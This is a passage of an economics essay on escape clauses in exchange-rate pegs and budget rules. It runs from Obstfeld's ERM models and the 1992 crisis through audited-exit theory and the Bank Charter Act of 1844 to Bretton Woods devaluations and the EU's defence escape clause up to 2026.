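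Members used the exit often at first. Obstfeld (1995), in *International Currency Experience*, names realignments in September 1979, October 1981, June 1982, March 1983, April and August 1986, and January 1987. These did not always offset the full gap between a member's inflation and Germany's, so a country with higher inflation could still lose some competitiveness. After January 1987 there were no realignments for nearly six years. The Netherlands had kept the guilder's rate against the mark unchanged since 1983.

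Italy in those years looked rather like a country in the bad outcome. Its unemployment rate in 1989 was 12.0 percent, against an average of 9.6 percent in the European Community. Labour costs per unit of output rose 6.3 percent, against 2.6 percent. The Italian treasury paid 12.7 percent on three-month bills, while the comparable German interest rate was 7.1 percent. If investors cared only about average returns, they were allowing for the lira to lose about 5 percent a year against the mark, even though it was not being devalued at the time.

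These figures are consistent with Obstfeld's model, but also with other explanations. He notes that Italy's large public debt also undermined its credibility. Net debt rose from 57 percent of annual output in 1978 to 118 percent in 1993, and investors could have doubted the lira for that reason alone. In the model, wage setters start afresh each period from the current exchange rate, so the excess in wages never accumulates, whereas in Italy the loss of competitiveness grew from year to year.

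A simulation in the 1995 paper comes closer to this. In it, firms revise their prices at different times, and markets suddenly start to believe that each period brings a 25 percent chance of a single 20 percent devaluation. Before any devaluation happens, domestic goods gradually become 5.6 percent more expensive relative to foreign ones, and output drops by nearly 3 percent. Obstfeld ran the simulation to explain failed attempts to stop inflation in developing countries, but the mechanism is the one he had described for Italy.

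He also questions how much the peg contributed to lower inflation. Inflation in France and Italy did converge on the German rate, and he thinks the system strengthened domestic support for this. But Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand reduced inflation without an exchange-rate commitment. A country that joined for the sake of discipline may have taken on the risk of the bad outcome for a benefit it could have had without the peg.

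### The crisis of 1992 and 1993

On 2 June 1992, Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which was to lead to a single European currency. Obstfeld suggests that, in the model's terms, the vote lowered *c*. If monetary union was now less likely, a government had less to lose by abandoning its parity, and its neighbours would more readily excuse a devaluation. France called a referendum for 20 September to restore confidence, but French opinion then moved against the treaty. Britain and Italy left the ERM on 16 September, and Spain devalued. In August 1993 most of the remaining members widened the permitted range to 15 percent either side of parity.

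An older explanation of such collapses comes from a 1979 model by Paul Krugman. In that model, the government prints money at a steady rate whatever happens, and its foreign reserves drain away. Speculators can see that the reserves will run out, so they buy whatever is left shortly before that happens. Obstfeld thinks this explains little about Europe in 1992, because industrial countries could borrow more reserves. In his view, a peg's survival depended on how much pain the government would accept to keep it.

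Sweden was outside the system but had pegged the krona to a basket of its members' currencies in May 1991. It was in recession, and its budget had swung from an average surplus of 2.5 percent of output to a deficit of 7.1 percent. When speculators attacked in September 1992, the central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent a year. At that rate, borrowing kronor for a week cost about 9.6 percent, so even a speculator certain of a 5 percent devaluation within the week would lose money by betting on it. Banks that needed overnight funds had to pay the same rate. The attack subsided after the political parties agreed to cut spending.

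Speculators returned in November. This time the central bank raised rates only a little, sold more than 160 billion kronor of foreign currency in six days, and let the krona float on 19 November. Obstfeld regards the lost reserves as a symptom of the government's weaker willingness to defend the peg. The government had already endured as much pain as it could in September, and after Britain and Italy had left, it had less to gain by proving its loyalty to European policy.

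Italy had an additional weakness, which Obstfeld describes in a separate model of government debt. If lenders expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest, and the government soon owes more. Devaluing then becomes more tempting, because if it raises prices, it reduces the real value of the debt. If a government has to refinance debt equal to a year's output and interest rates rise by 5 percentage points, it will owe an extra 5 percent of output after a year. The danger is smaller if the debt has many years to run, because the rate on most of it can't change.

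Most investors had not foreseen the crisis. A German who kept money in one-month sterling deposits from October 1990 to October 1992 earned 1.67 percent a year in marks, compared with 9.56 percent at home. For the lira, from January 1990, the figures were 6.42 and 9.22 percent. Their surprise fits a sudden change from one set of expectations to another, but investors also miss crises with ordinary causes. Italy's debts and Sweden's recession would have put pressure on any peg.

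France is a more useful case, because it is harder to say what was wrong with the franc. *Was the French Franc Crisis a Sunspot Equilibrium?* (Jeanne and Masson, 1997) compares two explanations of the speculation against the currency. In the first, speculators respond only to economic conditions. The second adds "sunspots", events with no economic importance that lead everyone to change expectations at once. The version with sunspots tracked the speculation better, partly because a model that allows unexplained jumps can fit more patterns. But Jeanne and Masson also found that it better explained how expectations responded to economic conditions, which the extra freedom does not guarantee.

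Obstfeld argues that economic conditions and self-fulfilling fears both play a part in currency crises. If a government has low unemployment, little short-term debt and no wish to surprise wage setters, fear of a crisis cannot bring one about. Bad conditions make a crisis possible, and a shift in expectations may then determine whether and when it happens. This account is sensible but difficult to refute, because it fits both the failure and the survival of a peg under the same bad conditions.

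### Tough policy that reduces credibility

Sweden abandoned its peg two months after raising its interest rate to 500 percent to defend it. This contradicts a common view that a government proves it is tough, and gains trust, by defending its peg despite great economic harm. Drazen and Masson (1994), in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, point out that a promise can fail even when the policymaker who made it is sincere. In their model, even a tough policymaker devalues if unemployment gets too high. If unemployment is also slow to fall, a defence that raises unemployment this year leaves the government closer to its limit next year.

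Suppose the public thinks a government is equally likely to be tough or weak. In an ordinary year, a tough government has a 5 percent chance of devaluing and a weak one has a 25 percent chance, so people put the overall chance at 15 percent. After the government defends its peg through a severe slump, people think it is 80 percent likely to be tough. If unemployment fell back at once, they would put the chance of a devaluation next year at 9 percent. But if unemployment stays high, the chances might be 20 percent for a tough government and 50 percent for a weak one, which makes 26 percent overall. People would then trust the peg less than they did before the slump, even though they think the government is more likely to be tough.

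Drazen and Masson tested this using the gap between French and German interest rates, which should widen when investors think the franc is more likely to be devalued. They found support for the idea that tough policy can lower credibility. The test covers only one pair of countries, and interest rates can differ for reasons other than fear of devaluation.

France had the conditions their argument requires. Its unemployment rate rose from 5.9 percent in 1979 to 10.5 percent in 1987 and was still 8.9 percent in 1990. Lombard (1994) attributes this to slow growth, and the slow growth mainly to restrictive policies meant to curb inflation and hold the franc's parity. Olivier Jeanne estimated a model for the franc that adds a feedback effect, in which higher unemployment makes people expect a devaluation, this expectation raises interest rates, and higher rates keep unemployment up.

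The argument is a warning about the conservative central banker of the previous section, who is less inclined to devalue in any given circumstances but may bring about worse ones. *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?* extends the point to public debt. When a shock can force a government to default, much of the standard advice on gaining credibility may no longer hold.

### Closing off the bad outcome

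Obstfeld's simplest remedy is a penalty so high that the government never devalues. This turns the escape clause back into a rigid peg, giving up the good outcome along with the bad one. He thinks this might be best where the risk of the bad outcome is substantial.

The penalty may need to be much higher than first appears. In the third example, if everyone trusts the peg, a penalty of about 55 stops the government from devaluing even after the worst possible shock. But if everyone expects a devaluation in every period, the government would rather accept that penalty than the unemployment. According to Obstfeld's equations, only a penalty above about 390 rules out every expectation of devaluation. A government that tests its commitment in quiet times can therefore greatly overestimate how strong that commitment is.

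A penalty could also rise with the size of the devaluation. Obstfeld leaves such schemes out of his analysis because he thinks they would help only if their designers knew the economy in great detail. In his model, a fine of 2α*k* for each percentage point of devaluation, with an equal reward for each point of revaluation, would exactly cancel the temptation to surprise wage setters. The government would then respond to shocks just as it would under full commitment, and there would be only one outcome. In the third example, the fine would be 9 per percentage point.

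Suppose the designers think the distortion is 1 percent when it is really 1.5 percent, and set the fine at 6. Wage setters realize that the government still has some reason to devalue, so they expect 4.5 percent in every period, nine times the designers' error. The average loss is about 14, compared with 11.25 under the rigid peg. Estimates of an economy's distortions are rarely accurate to half a percentage point, so this supports Obstfeld's doubts. He adds that real penalties, such as a minister's loss of standing, don't come from such calculations.

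Governments can also try to reduce the temptation to devalue. Labour-market reforms might reduce *k*, and longer-term borrowing protects the budget from a sudden rise in interest rates. In his model of government debt, Obstfeld finds that a government can avoid a crisis by borrowing enough in foreign currency, since devaluation doesn't reduce that debt. Borrowing too little this way can backfire, because the government may still be tempted to devalue to reduce its remaining debt in its own currency, and it would then have to devalue by more.

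European governments chose a single currency, which leaves a member with no parity to change. Obstfeld thought that institutions that bind a government could remove the bad outcome, but the crises of 1992 and 1993 convinced him that sovereign governments will, in some circumstances, break even the most solemn economic agreement. The euro made that harder by giving members no agreed way to leave, even in severe trouble.

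## Who should decide that an emergency is real?

If a finance minister says that hidden losses at the banks make a devaluation unavoidable, outsiders can't easily check. She may be reporting bad news early, or she may want cheaper debt and a boom before the next election. Outsiders can tell for themselves whether the country is at war, but most economic shocks are harder to see, and their size is even harder to judge.

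In 1985 the economist Matthew Canzoneri argued that the choice between rules and discretion is difficult because of this hidden information. If the public knows everything the central bank knows, a rule can state what the bank must do in each observable circumstance, and no discretion is needed. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) examines the case he left open, in which only the central bank observes the shock.

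### A cap that needs no judge

In their model, wage setters form an expectation of inflation, π<sup>e</sup>. The central bank then privately learns *s*, the inflation rate that would be best if unemployment were of no concern, and chooses actual inflation, π. In their leading example, society's loss is

½(*n* + π<sup>e</sup> − π)² + ½(π − *s*)²

The first bracket is unemployment, and *n* is its natural rate, the level when inflation is as expected. The central bank has the same goals as society but faces the usual temptation to create surprise inflation. It could claim in every period that its private information justified doing so.

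Athey and colleagues find that a legal ceiling on inflation is enough, although Canzoneri had expected the best arrangement to be complicated. The central bank can choose any inflation rate below the ceiling without having to explain its choice. The ceiling should be lower when the bank is more tempted to inflate, and if the temptation is strong enough, the ceiling should leave the bank no choice.

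Suppose, for example, that *n* is 1.5 percent and *s* is equally likely to take any value between −4 and 4 percent. Without a cap, the bank sets inflation at the midpoint between *s* and *n* + π<sup>e</sup>, and wage setters come to expect 1.5 percent inflation. The best cap is 1 percent, which binds half the time and lowers expected inflation to 0.5 percent.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Average loss |
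|---|---|---|
| Bank that can commit to an honest response | 0 | 2.46 |
| Cap of 1 percent | 0.5% | 3.00 |
| Full discretion | 1.5% | 3.58 |
| Zero inflation in all circumstances | 0 | 3.79 |

If *n* were 2.5 percent, the best cap would be about 0.55 percent and would bind 72 percent of the time. If *n* were 4 percent or more, the bank should have no discretion.

A cap is easy to enforce because everyone can see the inflation rate, even if they can't see the reason for it. But it helps the country least in the worst emergencies. When *s* is 4 percent, the bank in the example would choose 3 percent inflation if it were free to, and the loss would be 1. The cap holds inflation to 1 percent, and the loss is 5. The model also assumes that shocks in one period are unrelated to those in the next, so it does not cover a long crisis that the bank sees coming.

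### Why the largest claims get no extra room

Savings plans pose a similar problem. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider a person who wants to stop her future self from overspending but expects her needs to change in ways that only her future self can judge. If an outsider could verify those needs, she could write a contract that allowed more spending when they were high. Since no outsider can, she can only restrict her choices in advance.

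Suppose she has 100 to spend over two years, and her satisfaction from spending is logarithmic. Her need in the first year is equally likely to be low or high, and a high need makes spending in that year three times as valuable. Today she would like to spend 33 in the first year if the need is low and 60 if it is high. Whether she can offer herself both plans depends on how much her future self will care about the second year:

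- If her future self gives the second year at least 58 percent of the weight she gives it today, she can offer both plans. Her future self will choose the 60 only when the need is high.
- If the weight is between a third and 58 percent, she should still offer two plans, but they have to allow more spending than she would now like.
- If the weight is a third or less, she should allow only one amount, 50, whatever the need turns out to be.

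When needs can take any value within a range, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and everyone whose need is above some point gets the same amount to spend. Amador and colleagues explain that if people with the very highest needs could spend more than those just below them, they would spend more than the planner wants for any need, so restricting their choices slightly has no drawback. Depending on how needs are distributed, a minimum may be the whole solution, or the planner may do better by also wasting some money to make an option less tempting to people who don't need it.

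They suggest that the same reasoning can justify spending caps for governments, because citizens value public spending but the administration in office values it more. This is an uncomfortable result for an escape clause, because it means that without some way to check claims, a government facing a catastrophe should get no more room to spend than one facing a merely serious problem.

### A limit with an audited exit

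The result changes if someone can check whether the need is real. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an audit that reveals the true state of affairs at a cost, and examine when the best rule is "a threshold with an escape clause". Under such a rule, the better-informed party may choose anything up to a limit or request an audit. If the audit confirms a large enough need, the party gets exactly what that need justifies.

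Suppose a parliament delegates spending to a minister who always wants to spend 12 more than the country needs. Each side's loss is half the square of the gap between actual spending and what it wants, and an audit adds 50 to parliament's loss. The minister's spending limit is 105. If the country needs 115, holding her to the limit gives parliament a loss of 50, so an audit is worthwhile only when the need is above 115. If the need is 120, the minister wants 132. She asks for an audit because it would give her 120, which is closer to what she wants than 105.

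The exit also separates real emergencies from ordinary years. Without audits, a minister can get any amount set aside for an emergency just by claiming there is one. With audits, false claims fail, so the ordinary limit can be lower. Halac and Yared prove that when audits are cheap enough, a limit with an audited exit is the best rule if any auditing is worthwhile. They also prove that auditing every claim is never best, however cheap audits are, because parliament can always allow the minister the lowest justified amount without an audit.

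When audits cost more, the best rule may be for parliament to audit only middling claims and let the minister spend a very large fixed amount, say 140, without an audit. A minister with a need of 110 wants 122, so she would rather have 105 than 140. This works only because her bias is moderate. Parliament saves the cost of audits in the worst emergencies, but it has to give the ministers it does audit more than they need. A minister with a need of 125 wants 137 and could take 140 without an audit, so parliament must give her at least 134 if it audits her.

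Few parliaments would keep a promise to overpay after seeing the audit. Halac and Yared show that if the rule-maker can't commit to decisions that look wasteful afterwards, a limit with an audited exit is again the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile. The same is true if the informed party always wants as much as it can get, which may better describe a government short of money in a war.

This weaker commitment also makes the exit easier to use. In the example, parliament wants to hear only claims above 115. But if an audit reveals a need of 110, both sides will prefer 110 to 105, so parliament will give way, and the minister knows it. If an audit costs the minister nothing, she will ask for one whenever the need is above 105. If it costs her 50 as well, she will ask only when the need is above about 109. A rule-maker who expects to give way therefore has a reason to make asking unpleasant.

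### When the auditor is wrong

Halac and Yared assume that audits never err. They conjecture that their results would still hold if errors were small, and that very inaccurate audits would only waste money. Even a fairly good auditor might approve more false claims than true ones. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one year out of 20, and the auditor approves 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. If the government makes a claim every year, about two thirds of the approved claims will be false. If the cost of making a claim deters it in four out of five ordinary years, the share falls to about 30 percent.

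They also suggest that extreme states may be cheaper to verify because they are more visible. For example, an audit of whether the country is at war costs almost nothing and is rarely wrong. A banking crisis is harder to audit because the evidence may be incomplete or may not match what the government knows. *The Limits of Verifiability* models communication with this kind of gap. In this model, requiring proof improves communication when the two sides want very different things but can make it worse when they want nearly the same thing, because honest information that can't be proved is lost.

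A captured auditor is a bigger danger than a careless one. If the auditor approves every request, the government has full discretion, and the loss in the inflation example above would be 3.58, compared with 3.00 under a cap with no exit. A perfect auditor whose audits were free could reduce the loss to 2.46. If people can tell which kind of auditor they have, the exit is therefore worth having as long as the chance of capture is below about 48 percent. That figure would be lower if audits were costly or if the public couldn't determine the auditor's loyalty, because wage setters would then have to allow for capture even when the auditor was honest.

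### The Bank Charter Act of 1844

After 1844, Britain had something close to a monetary limit with an escape clause. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 divided the Bank of England into an Issue Department, which regulated the currency, and a Banking Department, which was to behave like an ordinary commercial bank. The Issue Department could issue £14 million of notes without gold backing. Beyond that, the supply of notes had to rise and fall with the gold reserve. Bordo and Kydland regard the act as further evidence of Britain's commitment to gold.

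The limit could cause trouble in a banking panic even when the Bank had plenty of gold. With £9 million of gold, for example, the Issue Department could put out £23 million of notes. If the public already held £20 million, the Banking Department had only £3 million left to lend. Once people feared that these notes would run out, they had a reason to borrow and hoard them, and the hoarding made the shortage worse.

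In the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government let the Bank issue unbacked notes beyond the limit while the Bank kept paying gold for its notes. Bordo and Kydland write that the policy relieved the pressure and that the Bank withdrew the extra notes soon afterwards.

Such a permission can help even before the Bank prints any extra notes, because people who have hoarded notes for fear that the Bank will run out no longer need to. In Obstfeld's model, by contrast, the existence of an exit creates a fear that then comes true. The effect depends on which promise the exit changes. In a banking panic, people feared that the Bank would stop lending, and the permission addressed that fear without changing the promise to pay gold.

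Keeping the notes convertible also reduced the harm ministers could do by lifting the limit when there was no panic, since anyone who distrusted the extra notes could have exchanged them for gold. Wrongly refusing to lift it would have been much more dangerous, because sound banks might have failed.

Ministers were also better judges of these crises than Pitt's government had been of the crisis in 1797. His government needed the Bank's money for a war, while relief in a banking panic mainly benefits private banks and their customers. But those groups had their own reasons to press for relief too early, and they could still have captured ministers.

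The arrangement still had a weakness, because after 1847 a bank that lent recklessly could reasonably expect the government to lift the limit again in the next crisis. The government did so twice within 20 years. Three cases are too few to prove that lifting the limit encouraged reckless lending.

Bordo and Kydland, citing Anna Schwartz, describe the crisis of 1866 as the last real banking panic in British history. The Bank then learned to follow the writer Walter Bagehot's advice to lend freely in a crisis, but at a penalty rate. Bordo and Kydland argue that this made the promise to pay gold more credible by removing one of the main threats to it. As evidence, they cite Barry Eichengreen's finding that private short-term capital flowed into Britain during the threatened crises of 1890 and 1907. Investors who expected a suspension would have taken their money out. But high interest rates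 may also have attracted investors, so the inflows do not measure trust alone.

### Two votes and an election

Sweden required two identical parliamentary decisions, with an election in between, to change its gold-standard laws, so the government of the day could not change them alone. The rule protects well against a captured judge, because a government that wanted to repay its debts in cheaper money would have to win the first vote, explain its plan to the voters, and win again in a new parliament. It also gives a mistaken parliament time to reconsider. But if most voters are debtors who would benefit from a cheaper currency, the election will only delay the change. And where few people can vote, as in Britain in 1819, the election would reflect the opinion of a small and perhaps unrepresentative group.

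The drawback is that a bank run can exhaust a gold reserve in days, while the next election may be years away. Two votes and an election could hardly have taken place between the outbreak of war in 1914 and Sweden's suspension of gold payments that year, so the rule seems to have done little to prevent a sudden exit. It was better suited to preventing a permanent change in the gold price. A country could let a minister suspend payments for a few months but require two votes for any change of parity. A government could still extend a temporary suspension repeatedly, as Britain did after 1815.

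### Audiences that punish and excuse

An exit can be judged by the public as well as by law or by auditors. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a monetary promise is credible when the people watching it can punish a government that breaks it. Voters can remove the government, unions can demand higher wages, and investors can take their money elsewhere. She calls these penalties audience costs. Unlike the fixed penalty in Obstfeld's model, an audience cost can depend on the circumstances. Ideally, the audience punishes unjustified departures severely and does not punish justified ones.

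Different audiences are suited to different parts of enforcing a commitment. Voters can impose the heaviest penalty, but millions of people can't agree in advance on a long list of acceptable excuses, and most don't follow monetary policy closely. Lohmann's example is the French franc's peg to the German mark. After German reunification, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set policy for German needs, which may have given France a good reason to leave the peg. She thinks French voters would have ignored the explanation and seen only a national humiliation.

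Specialists are better than the general public at judging whether an excuse is valid. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a money supply target every year and regularly missed it. Each time, it explained the miss to bankers, economists, unions and employers, who understood the explanation, and Lohmann finds that its reputation did not suffer. But a small group of experts can't vote a government out of office. Lohmann concludes that no ideal audience exists, and that a government has to approximate one by combining the audiences available.

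War is one of the few excuses that a whole electorate can recognize. Experts have to judge whether a complicated financial shock is a real emergency, so an escape clause for such shocks will have either a weaker penalty or a judge whose interests differ from the public's. Banks and bondholders, for instance, may readily excuse a departure that protects their own assets. Voters can also be too strict, and if they punish every devaluation, a government may keep a peg long after abandoning it would have been better for them.

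The Bundesbank had some protection against capture because any group trying to take control of it would have had to satisfy several others with different concerns. The public cared about inflation. The German states paid little attention to inflation but guarded their right to appoint most members of the bank's council. When the federal government tried to change the bank's structure in the 1950s and again after reunification, the states resisted. The government got most of what it wanted, but only after delay and political damage.

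Lohmann also recommends designing a commitment so that one part breaks first, as engineers do to protect the rest of a machine. She contrasts the German reforms, which hurt politicians, with the end of the gold standard, which hurt whole economies. The 1844 limit on notes is arguably a better British example of the principle than the gold standard, since ministers could set the limit aside while the Bank kept paying gold.

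The theory is hard to test, because an observer who sees a government escape punishment can always say that the audience excused it. Lohmann's own discussion of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries on condition that they reform their policies, has this problem. Borrowers often fail to meet the conditions, and she suggests that this may reflect either healthy flexibility or the lack of an audience that cares enough to punish anyone. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know, before any borrower offered an excuse, which excuses the audience would accept.

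## Do written conditions stop governments overusing an exit?

A treaty or constitution can settle in advance which excuses count. In 1944 the founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) allowed members to change their parities under stated conditions. The European Union later wrote exceptions into its limits on government deficits, and Germany wrote them into its debt brake, a constitutional limit on borrowing. These two budget rules don't fix a price, but they help protect the euro, because a member that cannot pay its debts will press for looser money or a rescue by the others.

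| | IMF parity clause | EU general clause | EU national clause | German debt brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Fundamental disequilibrium" | Severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU | Exceptional event outside a member's control that greatly affects its finances | Natural disaster or unusual emergency outside the state's control that seriously harms its finances |
| Who decides | The member, but the IMF may object to larger changes | Member governments, on the Commission's advice | Member governments, on the Commission's advice | A majority of all members of the Bundestag |
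| Cost of leaving | Loss of IMF loans if the IMF objects | Higher debt | Higher debt | Higher debt, with compulsory repayment |
| Duty to return | None, since a new parity replaces the old one | No end date when first used in 2020 | A time limit for each country | A repayment plan |

### Sterling under Bretton Woods

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944), negotiated at Bretton Woods, required each member to declare a parity in gold or dollars and keep market exchange rates within 1 percent of it. A member could propose a new parity only "to correct a fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase that the article on parities does not define. Economists usually took it to mean a lasting payments deficit that a country could not cure without high unemployment or trade barriers, but they could easily disagree about whether a particular deficit would last.

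The procedure was more precise than the trigger. The IMF could not object to a change of up to 10 percent from a currency's initial parity, counting all earlier changes. It could object to a change of up to a further 10 percent, but had to state its position within 72 hours if the member asked. It could take longer to decide on larger changes. The IMF had to agree to any change it believed was necessary, even if it disliked the member's social or political policies. A member that went ahead despite an objection lost access to IMF loans unless the IMF decided otherwise. France did this in 1948 and could not borrow again until 1954.

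Britain's initial parity was $4.03 to the pound, so it could have devalued to about $3.63 without anyone's permission. It could use this allowance only once. On 18 September 1949 it devalued by 30.5 percent, to $2.80, and from then on any further devaluation needed the IMF's agreement.

The British government had resisted devaluation for months, and Stafford Cripps, the chancellor, repeatedly denied that he would devalue. An American recession had reduced British exports, and Britain's gold and dollar reserves fell from about $1.9 billion in March to about $1.3 billion by the day of the devaluation. American officials already favoured a lower pound and the IMF agreed over a weekend, so the need for permission did not cause the delay.

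The second delay was much longer. Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 with a large payments deficit and ruled out devaluation almost at once. Labour had also devalued in 1949, when Wilson was a minister, and he did not want voters to see it as the party that always devalued. The United States now wanted the pound to hold, because it expected speculators to sell the dollar next. Wilson's government taxed imports and borrowed abroad, and in July 1966 it froze wages and cut spending. It still had to devalue the pound, to $2.40, on 18 November 1967. James Callaghan, who had defended the old rate for three years as chancellor, then left the Treasury.

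In *The Gold Standard, Bretton Woods and Other Monetary Regimes*, Bordo argues that the adjustable pegs of Bretton Woods invited speculative attack, which weakened the escape clause. Suppose that in 1967 a speculator sold pounds at $2.77, the bottom of the permitted range. If Britain devalued to $2.40, the speculator could buy them back at a profit of about 15 percent. If it did not, the speculator would at worst buy them back at $2.83, the top of the range, and lose about 2 percent. Ignoring interest, the bet was worth making if the chance of devaluation was above about one in nine.

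A chancellor who admitted that he was considering a devaluation would have started a run on the pound, so he had to deny it, and each denial made the eventual devaluation more embarrassing. The duty to consult the IMF made secrecy harder, and Britain consulted the Fund formally only at the last moment. The embarrassment acted as an unwritten penalty for using the clause, much like the personal penalty in Obstfeld's model, and it was strong enough to delay an exit that the Articles allowed.

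The delay mostly harmed the country. The Bank of England defended the rate by buying pounds at about $2.80, and after the devaluation each was worth $2.40, so it lost about $40 million on every £100 million it had bought. The public also lived through the wage freeze and spending cuts, which had failed to save the old rate. Devaluing in 1964 would have been painful too. Devaluation helps exporters only if wages do not rise to match, so Wilson would still have needed some of the same restraint. Even after the 1967 devaluation, the balance of payments did not move into surplus until 1969, after more tax rises and spending cuts.

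Sterling is a poor example of overuse, although the trigger was vague enough to allow it. Members of the European Monetary System also had no precise trigger, but they realigned often at first. Vague wording alone therefore does not determine how often governments use an exit.

The Bretton Woods system collapsed in 1971. Bordo argues that this was largely because the United States kept to a credible low-inflation policy for only a few years, so other members began to import its inflation and lost their reason to follow its lead. Yet in his comparison of the seven largest industrial economies, the years from 1959 to 1970 were the best on virtually all measures. Good economic results were evidently not enough to keep governments committed to their parities.

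### The European Union's general clause

The EU's budget rules, the Stability and Growth Pact, aim to keep each government's deficit below 3 percent of GDP and its debt below 60 percent. A government that runs too large a deficit can face an excessive deficit procedure, in which the EU sets a path for reducing it and can ultimately impose fines. A 2011 reform added a general escape clause that covers all members at once. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later said the financial crisis had shown the need for an orderly, temporary way to depart from the normal rules.

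The clause applies in "a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the Union as a whole". The Commission concluded on 20 March 2020 that the pandemic met this condition, and finance ministers agreed three days later, as the Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2020) records. This was the clause's first use, according to the Dutch bank ING's note *EU* (2020). In their joint statement, the ministers said the extra spending should be "timely, temporary and targeted" and that they remained fully committed to the pact.

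The decision to open the clause was easy to defend because governments had closed much of the economy and EU output fell by about 6 percent that year. A government could hardly have faked a downturn that large to get around the deficit limit.

Closing the clause was harder. In 2021 the Commission said this decision would depend mainly on when output returned to its level at the end of 2019. That happened around the end of 2021, and the clause was due to close after 2022. In May 2022 the Commission proposed keeping it open for another year because of the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. The EU economy grew by more than 3 percent in 2022, so it was not in the severe downturn that the clause's text describes. The clause stayed open until the end of 2023 because of dangers that were real but different from the emergency that had opened it.

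### The national clause for defence

Bruegel (2025), a Brussels research institute, explains that a reform in April 2024 set out two escape clauses. The general clause covers a deep recession across the EU or the euro area, and the national clause gives one country more room to respond to its own circumstances. The reform also shifted yearly supervision to a single measure, the growth of net expenditure, which excludes items such as interest payments. Each government now has a maximum growth rate for this spending, set for four or five years.

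The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026) lists three conditions for using the national clause. There must be exceptional circumstances outside the government's control, they must have a major effect on its public finances, and the extra spending must not endanger those finances over the medium term. The government requests use of the clause, the Commission assesses the request, and the Council of member governments decides. The Council must set a time limit.

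In March 2025 the European Commission invited all members to use this clause together for defence, arguing that Russia's war against Ukraine affected them all. This extended a clause for national problems to a shared one. The Council approved the first 15 requests on 8 July 2025, as Tidey (2025) reported for Euronews. Austria joined in February 2026, Spain in June and Italy in November. By late November, 19 of the 27 members had activated the clause, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*.

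The clause runs from 2025 to 2028. A government may exceed its spending limit by the amount its defence spending has risen since 2021, or since 2024 for some countries, up to a ceiling of 1.5 percent of GDP a year. If a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion raises defence spending from 1 to 2.2 percent of GDP, it can exceed its limit by €12 billion that year. If it raises defence spending to 3 percent, it can exceed the limit by €15 billion, and the normal rules apply to the other €5 billion. Military equipment that arrives after 2028 can still count if the government signed the contract in time and the total stays under the ceiling.

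### Proper use or routine exception?

This is arguably proper use. The trigger was a war, as under the gold standard, and no EU government started it to escape its budget limit. The clause also has a ceiling and an end date, and the Council will settle the exact amounts only when final spending data are available. A government that claims the extra room but does not spend more on defence should therefore gain nothing. This later check is a simple form of the audit discussed in the previous section.

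Defence spending rose 20 percent in 2025, to €418 billion, according to the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), which attributes part of the trend to EU loans and the escape clause. Part of the rise would have happened anyway. Estonia raised its military spending from 2.0 to 3.7 percent of GDP between 2021 and 2024, before the clause was available (Heimberger, *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, 2026).

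The Spanish case casts doubt on how strict the conditions were. Spain spent 0.9 percent of GDP on defence in 2024 and 1.0 percent in 2025, but the Council accepted that the increase had "a major impact" on Spain's public finances, partly because Spain was committed to spending more later. Italy's defence spending was flat at 1.3 percent of GDP from 2024 to 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia*, and Italy also qualified on the basis of its plans. The second condition excluded very little, although the ceiling limits what either country can gain.

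The EU also expanded the purposes for which governments could use the defence clause. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that when conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices, Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, asked for the clause to cover the cost of helping the worst-hit industries, and for the general clause to be reopened if things got worse. The EU granted part of this request. The European Commission's *Commission adopts guidance on fiscal flexibility for energy security measures* (2026) allows extra spending on energy security of up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total between 2026 and 2028. This spending counts towards the existing 1.5 percent ceiling.

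Under the guidance, only measures governments adopted after 28 February 2026 can qualify, and the Commission checks them case by case. Fossil-fuel subsidies and measures meant only to soften high prices do not qualify, according to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026). Even so, Il Foglio's *Giorgetti outlines the plan regarding the safeguard clause* (2026) describes an Italian plan to spend more on energy and less on defence under a clause designed for military spending.

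A further weakness is that finance ministers vote on one another's requests, and most of them have made one or may want to. A minister who refuses another country's doubtful request can expect to be refused later. The Commission's assessment provides some protection, but in this case the Commission had invited the requests.

At least one of the two clauses will have been in use every year from 2020 to 2028 except 2024, which is the best evidence that exceptions have become routine. The general clause loosened the rules for all kinds of spending, while the national clause is narrower, covering specified purposes up to a ceiling. The written terms seem to have limited the size of the exceptions much better than their frequency.

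The return may also be difficult, because higher defence spending is not temporary, as most wartime spending is. The Commission's projections suggest that if Spain used the clause in full, its deficit in 2028 would be 1.1 percentage points of GDP higher than under the original limits, and its debt 1.5 points higher. Heimberger argues that the clause only delays the adjustment. After 2028, governments that keep their larger armies will have to raise taxes or cut other spending. Social protection, which makes up about 40 percent of EU government expenditure, is the most exposed to cuts.

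That prospect could itself discourage overuse. Heimberger suggests that heavily indebted governments made little or no use of the clause because they expected a harder adjustment later, citing Portugal and Italy. But Italy had already asked to use the clause in September, and received permission within weeks of his article.

### Do countries with the clause keep the rules better?

Because 19 members have the national clause and eight do not, their records allow a rough comparison. In November 2026 the Commission warned 11 governments that they risked exceeding their spending limits. Comparing Yeni Şafak's list of those governments with the countries that have activated the clause gives the following result.

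| | Members | At risk of exceeding their limits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the national clause | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| Without it | 8 | 4 | 50% |

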